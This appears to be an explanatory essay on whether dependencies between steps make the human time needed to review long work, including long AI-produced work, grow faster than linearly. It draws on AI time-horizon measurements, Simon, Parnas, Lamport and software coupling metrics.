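# How dependencies between steps affect the time needed to review long work

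## Review time, steps and the dependencies between them

Reviewing a piece of work, such as a set of accounts, a mathematical proof or a code change, means checking it closely enough to decide whether to rely on it. The time this takes depends on how long the work is, and probably also on how its parts connect. A thousand unrelated invoices take about ten times as long to check as a hundred, but a thousand-line proof, where line 900 may use line 12, might take far more than ten times as long as a hundred-line proof. The general claim is that a reviewer can check loosely connected parts one by one, in time proportional to their number, while work whose steps depend heavily on one another takes disproportionately longer to check as it grows.

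### Why the growth of review time matters for AI

AI systems now produce long pieces of work, and the pieces are getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, expresses their ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after timing people with relevant expertise on two collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. The best models then had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase it tenfold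 in a year. From 2019 to 2025, it had doubled about every seven months.

The doubling time of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. Data on long tasks are also thin. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its collection and had estimated the rest. In addition, an hour of human work doesn't always represent the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted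 results for 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters more for forecasting AI progress than for review, because a reviewer has to read the work however difficult it was for the AI.

A more serious doubt is whether benchmark tasks resemble the work that people review. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google have released for their internal tasks. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived those horizons from a general index of capability, not from METR's own measurements of the same models, so the exact ratios deserve some caution. Still, benchmarks favour tasks that a program can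 score as a success or a failure, whereas messier work needs a human reviewer. The work people review is therefore probably not yet typically 27 hours long, though that figure is a fair indication of where its length is heading.

Long work is hard to oversee because human time is limited. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on how people might supervise capable AI systems, argues that a person could usually understand any one action after enough investigation, and plays down the usual concern about actions nobody could ever understand. But the systems take too many actions for people to investigate each one that thoroughly. Overseers therefore have to decide how much human time to spend per action, which limits how subtle a fault they can catch. If review time grows faster than the work, even a time allowance that rises in proportion to task length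 will fall further and further short.

Economists have made a similar point about companies. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray summarises a paper by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, which argues that AI makes work cheap to produce but not cheap to judge, and that checking will become harder, and often slower, as systems take on longer and riskier tasks. Few would dispute that checking such tasks takes longer, but how much longer remains an open question, because an increase in review time is compatible with every rate of growth discussed below.

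### Steps, premises and the dependency graph

In an example from a discussion beneath the oversight essay, someone instructs an AI system to fix a bug. The system writes code, runs some tests and submits the change. The reviewer must judge how good the change is and whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole. This requires understanding some of the existing code, the tests the system added and the purpose of the task. Very little of that is visible in the changed lines.

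A *step* is the smallest piece of work that a reviewer judges as right or wrong, such as an inference, a function or a calculation. A step's *premises* are the earlier steps whose results it uses directly. The *dependency graph* of the work has a node for each step and an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it. *Coupling* is a general term for how much the steps depend on one another.

Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, draw graphs of this kind for questions that a language model can answer only by combining several facts. Each node holds a sub-question, its answer and the supporting evidence, and an arrow from step *i* to step *j* means that answering *j* requires the answer to *i*. The arrows never form a loop, so a reviewer can always read the work in an order that puts every premise before the steps that use it.

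An arrow in the graph shows only direct dependence. If step 1 supports step 2, and step 2 supports step 3, the graph has an arrow from 1 to 3 only if step 3 also uses the result of step 1 directly. Liu and colleagues call an arrow drawn without that direct use a shortcut and treat it as a mistake. Step 3 still depends on step 1 indirectly, because a wrong answer at step 1 can affect it through step 2.

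Few reviewers receive a dependency graph with the work, so most have to reconstruct it, and the reconstruction can be wrong even when the graph is small. When Liu and colleagues gave models only a question and some candidate paragraphs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 92% of the dependencies in two-step questions and 81% in four-step questions. Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, recovered 78% and 34%. These are older models and small graphs, and the result does not carry over directly to human reviewers. But people who review code or proofs also have to find dependencies that nobody wrote down.

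Some work does not need to be checked step by step. In the same discussion, a reader asked what it would mean to understand a single left turn by a maze-solving AI, apart from its plan for the whole maze. The reply was that a reviewer can probably look at where the system ends up and how long the route was. Dependencies between steps hardly affect the reviewer when the outcome is that easy to test, but they matter when the only way to trust the result is to trust the steps that led to it.

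### Linear, sublinear and superlinear growth

*Review time* means the hours that people spend checking. Let T(n) be the review time for work of n steps. A convenient form is

T(n) = c · n^a

where c is the time for a single step and the exponent a sets the growth. Doubling the work multiplies the review time by 2^a. Growth is *linear* if the review time doubles too, *sublinear* if it less than doubles, and *superlinear* if it more than doubles.

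To see the size of the effect, suppose that reviewing a one-hour task takes six minutes, and that the number of steps in a task is proportional to the hours of human work it takes. The table extends this to a 27-hour task.

| Exponent a | Growth | Review time when the work doubles | Review time for a 27-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | sublinear | × 1.6 | 1 hour |
| 1 | linear | × 2 | 2.7 hours |
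| 2 | superlinear | × 4 | 73 hours |

When a = 1, review takes a tenth as long as the work, whatever the work's length. When a = 2, reviewing a ten-hour task takes ten hours, and a person could do any longer task faster than they could review it. Linear growth is still a problem for an overseer with a fixed number of reviewers if tasks become ten times longer in a year, but reviewing still takes less time than doing the work.

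Review time need not grow with the same exponent at every length. Suppose a reviewer needs two hours to learn the background and then six minutes for each step. Twenty steps take four hours and forty take six, so the growth looks sublinear even though each step takes the same time. At two thousand steps, the preparation is only about 1% of the total, and the growth is almost linear. An exponent measured on short work can therefore give wrong estimates for long work.

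Review time also differs from *calendar time*, the time until the review is finished. Six people who each review one of six independent parts may finish in a sixth of the time, but together they spend as many hours as one person would, plus the time needed to coordinate. The oversight essay makes a similar distinction between throughput and latency. Throughput is low when a fixed budget produces too few judgements, and latency is high when judgements come too late, for example when AI agents sit idle waiting for approval.

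Review time also depends on *review effectiveness*, the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds. Reviewers can make review time grow as slowly as they like by checking less carefully. A reviewer who spends one hour on every submission has a = 0, but will miss more defects as the submissions get longer. A growth rate therefore means little unless effectiveness stays the same across the lengths compared. If a team finds 80% of the defects in 100 steps after two hours, and 50% of the defects in 200 steps after four, its review time has grown linearly only because it found a smaller share of the defects in the longer work.

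Finding the same share of defects at any length is a fairly lenient standard for long work. If there is on average one defect in every 50 steps and a reviewer finds 80% of them, then 100 steps contain two defects on average, of which the reviewer misses 0.4, and 1,000 steps contain 20, of which the reviewer misses four. To keep the average number missed at 0.4 in 1,000 steps, the reviewer would have to find 98% of the defects. If a single undetected error can ruin the whole result, the reviewer has to check each step more carefully as the work grows, and review time may then grow superlinearly even when no step depends on any other. The argument about dependencies is separate and concerns the extra time needed to find the same share of defects.

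### The argument for superlinear growth

That argument rests on six assumptions. (The word "premise" would be natural here, but it already has a meaning for steps.)

1. When two parts of the work have no dependencies between them, a reviewer can check each one alone.
2. When one part uses results from another, the reviewer cannot settle whether it is right without knowing what the other part established.
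3. People can hold only a few items in mind at once.
4. A reviewer who has lost an earlier result must read it again or *re-derive* it, which means working it out afresh.
5. An early error can spread to the steps that rely on it, so that one mistake makes work for the reviewer in many places.
6. Coupling grows with the length of the work: in longer work, each step tends to have more premises.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the sixth assumption, or another with the same effect, but people who make the argument often leave it unstated. Suppose every step has three premises, however long the work is, and the reviewer has forgotten all three each time. Checking the step takes ten minutes and rereading each premise takes five, which makes 25 minutes a step. A hundred steps then take about 42 hours and two hundred take about 83. The dependencies make the review take two and a half times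 as long, but the time still grows linearly with the number of steps, so in the formula c is higher and a is still 1.

Review time grows superlinearly only if the time *per step* rises as the work gets longer. This would happen if the number of premises per step grew, or if that number stayed the same but each premise took longer to recover. A reviewer who has forgotten a premise may be unable to understand it without also recovering the premises behind it, and the ones behind those, so that each new step adds to what must be recovered. Early errors could have a similar effect if, in longer work, each one forced the reviewer to recheck a longer stretch of later steps.

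Whether coupling grows with length surely depends on the kind of work. Adding invoices to a batch doesn't make them depend more on each other. A longer proof may use its early lemmas throughout, or only in one chapter. Software engineers put a lot of effort into stopping coupling from growing along with their programs, which suggests both that it tends to grow and that people can limit it.

### Three layouts of the same 24 steps

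The effect of dependencies is easiest to see when everything else stays the same. This example arranges 24 steps in three ways. Each step is equally hard to check when the reviewer has its premises at hand.

In layout A, the steps form six separate chains of four, as in six short calculations on unrelated data. Each step after the first in a chain uses the result of the step before it, and no step uses a result from another chain. Each chain therefore has three dependencies, for a total of 18.

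In layout B, the 24 steps form one chain. Each step after the first has exactly one premise, the step just before it, so there are 23 dependencies. A long algebraic derivation, in which each line transforms the previous one, has nearly this structure.

In layout C, every step directly uses the results of all earlier steps. Step 2 has one premise, step 3 has two, and step 24 has 23. The total is 24 · 23 / 2 = 276 premises, the most that 24 steps can have. Little real work is this interdependent, but a rulebook in which each new rule has to take account of every existing one comes close.

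Layouts B and C have different totals, but in both, the last step relies on all 23 others, directly or through intermediate steps, and the steps can be read in only one order. They differ in how many earlier results a reviewer needs while checking a step, which is at most one in layout B and up to 23 in layout C.

When the work doubles to 48 steps, twelve chains of four have 36 dependencies and a single chain has 47, so the number per step hardly changes in either layout. Layout C has 1,128, about four times as many as it has with 24 steps. Only layout C satisfies the sixth assumption.

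## When checking each part separately is enough

In layout A, a reviewer can check the six chains one at a time. A reviewer can check layout B in almost the same way, even though its last step relies on all 23 others. For example, checking whether step 12 follows from step 11 doesn't require knowing anything about steps 1 to 10. By doing this for every step, the reviewer checks the whole derivation while looking at no more than two steps at a time.

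### Why local checks add up

If the starting points are true and every step follows from its premises, the conclusion is true. When the steps are ordered so that premises come first, the first step uses only the starting points, so its result is true. Each later step follows from statements already known to be true, so its result is also true. This property, *local soundness*, means that checking each step correctly is enough to check the whole.

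Each local check tests only whether a step is right if its premises are. A step can pass and still have a wrong result because something before it was wrong. In layout B, passing 23 of the 24 checks therefore doesn't make the conclusion nearly certain, because if step 3 fails, everything after it is unsettled.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to mathematical solutions written by a language model. It defines a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Models identified errors more accurately, by 6 to 16 percentage points, when they judged whether each step followed from its premises alone instead of from the whole solution so far. Irrelevant text is known to distract language models, so the gain for people could be smaller or larger.

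Local soundness requires, among other conditions, that the premises be explicit. Lamport (1998), in *Composition*, gives the example of a proof about a digital clock that displays the hour. One step replaces the rule "take the remainder after dividing by 12, then add 1" with "go from 12 to 1, otherwise add 1". The rules agree for every hour from 1 to 12, but for hour 25 the first gives 2 and the second gives 26. The step therefore needs the premise that the hour is always between 1 and 12, which is true but had not been established in the proof. Most people who know clocks would assume this without noticing, which is probably why reviewers miss such gaps.

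A *module* is a group of steps with many dependencies inside it and few to the outside, and its *interface* is a short statement of what it needs and what it guarantees. Someone checking one module reads only the interfaces of the others. The argument for steps then applies to modules too, provided the interfaces are complete. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) mentions a circuit that works correctly when each input is 0 or 1, but not when an input line has an improper voltage of 1/2. Unless the interface rules out such inputs, checking the circuit alone doesn't show that it will work once it is connected to other equipment.

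Finally, the modules must not affect each other except through their interfaces. For example, two calculations in a spreadsheet may look independent even though one overwrites a cell that the other reads.

Meeting the first condition can take a lot of work if nobody recorded the premises. Mukherjee and colleagues tried asking a model about every pair of steps. For 24 steps this takes 276 questions, as many as layout C has premises, even if the steps form a single chain. They also tried asking for all of a step's premises at once. That takes only one question per step, but the model has to reread all the earlier steps each time, which adds up to 276 steps read. So the work of finding dependencies can grow superlinearly even when the number of dependencies doesn't. The reviewer avoids most of this work if the author writes down the premises while working.

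### Nearly separate modules

Few real pieces of work divide into independent modules. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes the more usual case and introduces it with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable subassembly, ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

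Suppose there is one chance in a hundred of an interruption while either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch with probability 0.99^1000, or about 44 times in a million attempts, and loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but he finishes each with probability 0.99^10, about 90%, and an interruption costs him about five parts' worth of work. Simon multiplies the three ratios:

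(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99^10 / 0.99^1000) ≈ 4,000

Tempus therefore needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. This estimate is too high because it counts only five parts' worth of work for each of Hora's attempts, but successful attempts take ten. Correcting this lowers the ratio to about 2,000.

For review, how fast the time grows with the number of parts matters more than the ratio between the two watchmakers' times. On Hora's plan, a watch of 10,000 parts has 1,111 assemblies, so it takes him about ten times as long as a watch of 1,000 parts, while Tempus would practically never finish one. A reviewer is in Hora's position if their verdict on a finished module stays valid after they put it down. Tempus's case exaggerates the difficulty for other reviewers, because people don't forget everything when they are interrupted.

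Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* when its parts interact strongly within modules and only weakly between them. His example is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Within hours, the cubicles in any one room reach almost the same temperature, but the differences between rooms take days to disappear. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run and later depends only on the average temperatures of the others, so one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building. An interface similarly gives a reviewer a short summary in place of a module's details.

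Dependencies in a proof differ from heat leaks in one respect. Ignoring a small leak through a wall causes only a small error in estimating the next room's temperature, but a single dependency between two modules of a proof can pass on an error in full. When modules have few connections, the reviewer has less to read but still has to check every connection.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common and that systems in which every part affects every other about equally were much rarer. Part of his explanation was Hora's advantage, that systems with stable parts form faster. But he also allowed that people may fail to notice or understand the second kind, because analyzing it could take more memory and calculation than they can manage. If so, the work people have built and checked so far is a biased sample, and is weaker evidence of how interdependent the parts of work can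 become.

### Information hiding

Dividing work into modules doesn't guarantee that reviewers can check each one separately. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for the same small program. The program takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and lists all the rotations alphabetically.

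The conventional design has separate modules for reading the lines, rotating them, sorting them and printing the result, and another to control the sequence. The modules share tables in memory, which hold the text packed four characters to a unit of storage. To understand the printing module, a reader has to know something about the first three, because the way they work determines the layout of the tables. Parnas concluded that this design would "only be comprehensible as a whole".

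In the alternative design, one module stores the lines, and only that module depends on how they are stored. Other modules call a function, CHAR(r, w, c), to get character c of word w in line r. Changing how the program packs characters requires changes to every module in the conventional design but only one in the alternative. Parnas's principle, *information hiding*, is that each module should hide a design decision from the others, preferably a difficult one or one that is likely to change.

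The two designs have five and six modules, and Parnas pointed out that the finished programs could be identical in the form the computer runs. The number of modules is therefore a poor guide to how much a reviewer must know to check one of them. That depends on which facts the modules share, and a designer can change this without changing what the program does. Parnas reported no measurements of reading time, though. He called the difference in comprehensibility his subjective judgement, and the program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two.

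An interface can also include unnecessary guarantees. Parnas specified the order in which the rotating module supplied its rotations, and later called this a design error because it ruled out implementations that would have worked just as well. Unnecessary guarantees also add to a reviewer's work, because each is one more fact that other modules may rely on.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists have turned reliance on interfaces into formal rules. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, as Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) describe it in *Learning to divide and conquer*, a verifier checks each component separately while making assumptions about its surroundings. Namjoshi and Trefler (2000) give a typical rule for two modules:

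1. Module 1 guarantees h, assuming f.
2. Module 2 guarantees g, assuming h.
3. Therefore the two modules together guarantee g, assuming f.

Suppose module 1 turns a shop's receipts into a list of amounts, and module 2 adds up the list. The assumption f is that the receipts are complete and legible. The guarantee h is that the amount on every receipt appears on the list exactly once, in euros, and the guarantee g is that the total equals the shop's takings. Someone checking module 2 can assume h and doesn't need to see the receipts.

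The rule is harder to apply when each module relies on the other. Abadi and Lamport describe two programs that repeatedly copy each other's number. One sets c to the current value of d, the other sets d to the current value of c, and both numbers start at 0. One program guarantees that c stays 0 if d does, and the other guarantees the reverse. Together they keep both numbers at 0, because neither program could be the first to break its guarantee. This reasoning fails if each program instead guarantees that its number eventually becomes 1 if the other does. Each program still passes its own check, since it will copy a 1 if the other number becomes 1 and stays there, but together they leave both numbers at 0 forever.

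The two examples differ because a guarantee that a number stays 0 can only be broken at a particular moment, while a guarantee that it eventually becomes 1 has no moment at which it fails. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport therefore require a module's guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption. The value of c at one moment then depends on the value of d a moment earlier, so the reasoning has a starting point and is no longer circular. Modules can rely on each other as long as the dependencies between individual steps don't form a loop.

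Writing the interfaces also takes work. Namjoshi and Trefler warn that finding a suitable h can be hard, and Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, found that success on large problems depended critically on constructing suitable simplified versions of the modules. Păsăreanu and colleagues automated the search for assumptions, using what failed attempts revealed to make the assumptions more precise. Even with automatic assumptions, the benefit can be small. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tried every way of dividing each system in a set into two parts. Dividing the systems let their tools handle larger ones in only a few cases, and those were only slightly larger. The tools explore a program's possible states, so the resources they need may differ a lot from those a human reviewer needs.

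### The cost of checking in modules

Heiser (2025), in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, gives a short calculation of what modules could save. He starts from evidence that the length of a formal proof about a program grows with the square of the length of its specification, which is the precise statement of what the program must do. If checking a body of size S costs S², then each of k equal modules has size S/k and costs (S/k)². The total is

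k · (S/k)² = S²/k

Ten modules therefore take a tenth as long to review as one undivided body. If the number of modules, k, stays fixed as the work gets longer, review time still grows quadratically. If each module instead has a fixed size m, there are S/m modules and the total is m · S, which grows linearly.

| Size S | Undivided | Always ten modules | Modules of size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
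| 200 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 400 | 160,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |

Heiser calls this argument vastly over-simplified, partly because modules differ in size and the largest ones dominate the effort. If a body of size 100 has one module of size 91 and nine of size 1, the effort is 8,290, compared with 1,000 for ten modules of size 10. The module specifications are also almost certainly longer in total than the specification of the whole. If this adds two units to every module of size 10, the effort for each rises from 100 to 144. That is 44% more, but the total still grows linearly.

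Heiser's remaining caveat, that someone has to prove that the modules fit together, is the most serious for long work. If every pair of modules needs a check, ten modules need 45 checks and twenty need 190, so the growth is quadratic again. If each module has only a few neighbours, the number of checks is proportional to the number of modules. Hora's plan also avoids quadratic growth. Ten modules form a group whose interface is no longer than a single module's, and ten groups are then combined in the same way. This adds about one group for every nine modules, so the total amount of checking still grows linearly. The plan fails if the interfaces get longer at each level, as they would if a group had to expose most of what its members do. Heiser doubts that modules would greatly reduce the effort of verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel in which almost everything connects to everything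 else.

Lamport goes further and argues that dividing a proof in this way doesn't shorten it, because the divided proof contains the same steps in a different arrangement, plus the work of inventing and checking the assumptions. He makes an exception for parts small enough for a computer to check exhaustively, and accepts that people have to reason separately about a component meant for several systems.

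Lamport and Heiser seem to disagree mainly about how much the proof of one module needs to mention. In Heiser's formula, the effort a module takes depends only on its own size. Lamport observes that the proof usually rests on an *invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout, and that the invariant for one process has to mention the other's variables unless the two don't communicate. The two views are compatible if there are few dependencies between modules, because a well-organised undivided proof would then be short too. In that case the saving comes from having few dependencies rather than from labelling parts as modules. The labels may still help a person by showing what they can safely ignore, but a count of proof steps doesn't include that benefit.

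### A model with independent decisions

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, also arrives at linear growth, for all the effort that a person puts into a task carried out by an AI system. A task consists of E decisions. The person has to specify what they want, verify the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces. Total effort is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

where ν is the share of decisions so novel that the person must spell out what they want, and c_v, c_c and c_d are the average costs per decision of verifying, correcting and dividing. Better AI systems reduce these numbers without changing the exponent. In Liang's simulations, effort per decision varied from 0.36 to 1.99 between configurations, while the fitted exponents all lay between 0.999 and 1.004.

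The simulations treat every decision as independent, so they were almost certain to find that effort grows linearly. Liang acknowledges that the linearity is "assumed into the model" by giving each decision a constant amount of effort. Liang considers only one kind of dependence, in which a high-level instruction settles many later decisions. This would reduce the effort and might make its growth slightly sublinear.

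Dependencies can also make verification time grow faster than linearly. Liang's argument shows only that a person has to inspect at least some fixed share of the output, so verification takes at least c_v · E. The model is linear because it treats this minimum as the actual time. If checking a decision also means recovering D earlier ones, and each takes r to recover, verification takes (c_v + r · D) · E. This is quadratic in E if D grows in proportion to E, as the number of premises per step roughly does in layout C.

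Liang's treatment of errors relies on the same assumption. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the reviewer wants each stretch of work to have at least an 80% chance of containing no errors, they have to check in every 22 steps. A task of 1,000 steps then needs about 45 checks, and one of 2,000 steps about 90. Total effort grows linearly with the number of steps only if the ninetieth check takes no longer than the first, which is doubtful if the reviewer has to remember what they established in the previous 89.

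Liang's model includes interactions between people but not between decisions. Every pair in a team of n has to coordinate, which adds effort proportional to n(n − 1)/2. Total effort still grows linearly with E because the best team size grows only with the square root of E. Adding a similar term for pairs of decisions would make effort grow with the square of E.

### Correct modules that fail together

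Suppose one module calculates how much fuel an aircraft needs in pounds, and another controls the pump and reads the figure as kilograms. Each module is correct on its own and passes its review, but the aircraft takes on more than twice the fuel it needs. The interface is incomplete because it specifies a number without a unit. If it had specified the unit, one of the modules would have failed its review. Reviewers can find such errors quickly by comparing what the two sides of each interface assume, but someone has to think to ask about units.

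*Shared state*, meaning data that several modules can read and change, is harder to check. Lamport discusses Owicki and Gries's method for checking processes that run at the same time and share variables. Before each instruction, the author writes a claim about what is true at that point. The reviewer checks that each instruction makes the next claim in its own process true, and that no instruction can make a claim in another process false. Six processes of four instructions need 24 checks within processes and 480 between them. Twelve such processes need 48 and 2,112. Most of the checks between processes are trivial if the processes change different variables, so limiting which modules can change which data, as Parnas's storage module does for the stored text, removes most of the work.

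A wrong interface can mislead a reviewer even when every module satisfies it. Heiser illustrates this with a function that sorts a list of integers. Suppose its specification requires the output to be a list of integers in increasing order, with the same length as the input. A function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies all three conditions. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules this function out, but still allows one that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification also has to require each number to occur as often in the output as in the input.

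Strict local checking would catch some of these errors. If a later module needs the original numbers, its reviewer can't confirm from the incomplete specification that the module will receive them, so the check fails. But a reviewer may see the name "sort" and assume that the function does what sorting functions normally do. And if the specification of the whole program has the same gap, every local check can succeed while the program returns the wrong numbers. Finding that error requires comparing the whole program's specification with what its users wanted, and that specification also gets longer as the work grows.

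## How coupling between steps is measured

Most work is more tightly coupled than Simon's nearly separate rooms and less so than a densely connected system like seL4. Placing a piece of work within that range requires a measure of coupling, but the available measures can rank the same two pieces of work in opposite orders.

### Counting dependencies

The simplest measure is the average number of premises per step. It is 0.75 in layout A (18 dependencies), 0.96 in layout B (23) and 11.5 in layout C (276).

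*Density* compares the number of dependencies with the largest number possible. Work of n steps without loops can have at most n(n − 1)/2 dependencies, so

density = dependencies / (n(n − 1)/2)

This gives 6.5% for layout A, 8.3% for B and 100% for C. Density is misleading when two pieces of work differ in length. If layout B doubles to 48 steps, each step after the first still has one premise, but the density halves to 4.2% because the number of possible dependencies roughly quadruples. A low density in long work therefore doesn't show that its steps are easier to check separately.

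A *design structure matrix* is a grid that shows which steps depend on which. It has one row and one column for each step, and a mark in row i and column j if step i uses the result of step j. When the steps are in reading order, all the marks lie below the diagonal. In layout B, the marks form an unbroken line just below the diagonal. Layout A has the same line with a gap after every third mark, and in layout C the marks fill the whole triangle below the diagonal.

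Software engineers also count dependencies for each part of a program. A part's *fan-out* is the number of other parts it uses, and its *fan-in* is the number that use it. A step's fan-out is its number of premises. Many programs consist of classes, which combine data with the functions that work on them. A class's *coupling between objects* is the number of other classes that it uses or that use it. If each step were a class, the average would be 1.5 in layout A, 1.9 in B and 23 in C.

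Adding fan-in and fan-out hides a difference that matters to a reviewer. The reviewer has to look up many premises to check a step with a high fan-out, while a mistake in a step with a high fan-in can affect many other steps. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes a finding by Myers that software classes with a high fan-out change faster than those with a high fan-in, possibly because programmers are reluctant to alter a class that many others use.

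### Propagation cost

Unlike those counts, *propagation cost* includes indirect dependence. Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak describe it in *Hidden Structure* as the fraction of a system that a change to a randomly chosen part could affect, directly or through a chain of dependencies. It equals the number of ordered pairs of steps in which the first can reach the second by following the arrows, divided by n². Each step counts as reaching itself.

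In a chain of four steps, the first step reaches four (including itself), the second three, the third two and the last one, for a total of 10. Layout A has six such chains, so its propagation cost is 60/576, or 10.4%. In layout B the total is 24 + 23 + … + 1 = 300, so its propagation cost is 300/576, or 52.1%. Layout C has the same total, because its extra arrows only join steps that layout B already connects indirectly. Propagation cost counts the possible routes for an error but does not measure how likely the error is to follow them.

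### The boundary

How much a reviewer must remember depends on how many earlier results are still needed. In *A universal bound on the space complexity of Directed Acyclic Graph computations*, Bilardi and De Stefani (2024) define the *boundary* after step i, for a given reading order, as the number of steps among the first i that at least one later step uses directly. The count rises by one when a step produces a result that a later step will use, and falls by one after that result's last use. The paper is about the memory that computations need, but the count also applies to review. A reviewer who can hold one more result than the largest boundary can check all the work in that order without going back.

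In layout B, each step needs only the latest result, so the boundary is never more than 1. In layout C, every result stays in use until the end, so the boundary rises by one with each step and reaches 23 just before the last. In layout A, the boundary depends on the reading order. It is at most 1 if the reviewer finishes each chain before starting another, but 6 if the reviewer checks the first step of all six chains, then the second step of all six, and so on. The steps in layouts B and C have only one possible order.

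| Measure | Layout A | Layout B | Layout C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises per step | 0.75 | 0.96 | 11.5 |
| Density | 6.5% | 8.3% | 100% |
| Propagation cost | 10.4% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Largest boundary | 1 or 6 | 1 | 23 |

Errors can therefore spread as widely in layout B as in layout C, even though the reviewer has to remember very little. Work can also limit the spread of errors but require the reviewer to remember a lot. Suppose a final theorem uses 23 lemmas, none of which uses another. This work has 24 steps and 23 dependencies, so it has the same density and the same number of premises per step as layout B. But its propagation cost is only 47/576, or 8.2%, which is lower than layout A's, and its largest boundary is 23 in any reading order, as high as layout C's.

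A reviewer would still much prefer the 23 lemmas to layout C. A reviewer who remembered nothing would have to reread each lemma only once, at the final step, but would have to reread 276 results in layout C. No single number captures coupling, so the most useful measure depends on whether the concern is rereading, memory or the spread of errors.

### Size, depth and difficulty

The size of a piece of work is its number of steps, which is 24 in every layout. The work's depth is the number of steps on its longest path of dependencies. Depth is 4 in layout A and 24 in both B and C, so it can't distinguish a chain from a dense web. Very large work can be shallow. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, analysed the main mathematics library for Lean, a programming language whose software checks proofs. The library's 308,129 declarations (definitions, theorems and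 similar items) form only 84 layers.

Difficulty is how hard a step is to check when its premises are at hand. Coupling adds the work of finding, remembering or recovering those premises. A step with no premises can still be very difficult, as when a reviewer has to decide whether a new definition captures the intended idea.

### Coupling in real software

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, calculated the propagation cost for pairs of programs that do similar jobs but come from different kinds of organisation. One program in each pair came from a dispersed open-source community and the other from a small, close-knit team, usually inside a company. The programs in each pair were roughly similar in size, except that Solaris had nearly twice as many files as the version of Linux it was paired with. They counted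 one source file as depending on another if it called a function in that other file.

| Type of program | Dispersed community | Propagation cost | Close-knit team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux (larger version) | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
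| Operating system | Linux (smaller version) | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

In every comparison, the close-knit team's program had the higher propagation cost, by a factor of 2.3 to 6.1. The sample is small and includes only successful open-source projects, so it may exaggerate the usual difference between the two kinds of organisation. For review, it matters more that programs with the same function and similar size can differ this much.

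Density is a poor substitute for propagation cost because the arrangement of dependencies can matter more than their number. Of the two spreadsheets, Gnumeric had a slightly higher density than StarCalc (1.6% compared with 1.4%) but less than half the propagation cost.

Source files can depend on each other in loops, unlike the steps of a proof. StarCalc must have such loops, because without them a program with as many files could have a propagation cost of at most about 50%, and StarCalc's is higher. Baldwin and colleagues call the largest group of files that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly, the *core*. A reviewer can't work through a core as they would a chain, because no reading order puts every file before the files that depend on it.

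### Whether coupling grows with the length of the work

The argument for superlinear review time assumes that steps in longer work tend to have more premises. The evidence for this is mixed.

*An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (Decan et al., 2017) tracked seven growing collections of reusable software packages, such as npm for JavaScript. Together they held more than 830,000 packages. The number of dependencies per package rose in four collections and remained stable in the other three, and neither the size nor the age of a collection seemed to explain the difference. *Evolution of a Modular Software Network* (2011) found that in Debian, a collection of packages that together form an operating system, the share of dependencies between different modules fell as the collection grew. New packages relied mainly on existing ones in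 their own module. Nobody reviews a whole collection as a single piece of work, so these findings are only weak evidence about review.

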